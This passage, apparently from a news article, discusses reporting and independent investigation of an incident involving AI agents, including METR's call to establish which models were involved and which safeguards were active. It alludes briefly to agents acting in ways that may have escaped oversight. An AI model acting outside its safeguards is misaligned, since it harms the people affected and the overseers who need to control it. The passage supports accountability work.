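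Reporting would help most if it covered events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the agents' first messages in May. METR has called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the developer's proposed remedies address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but a narrower one could make the basic facts public sooner. Laboratories could ask similar questions after an accident, starting with whether a person or software chose the experiment.
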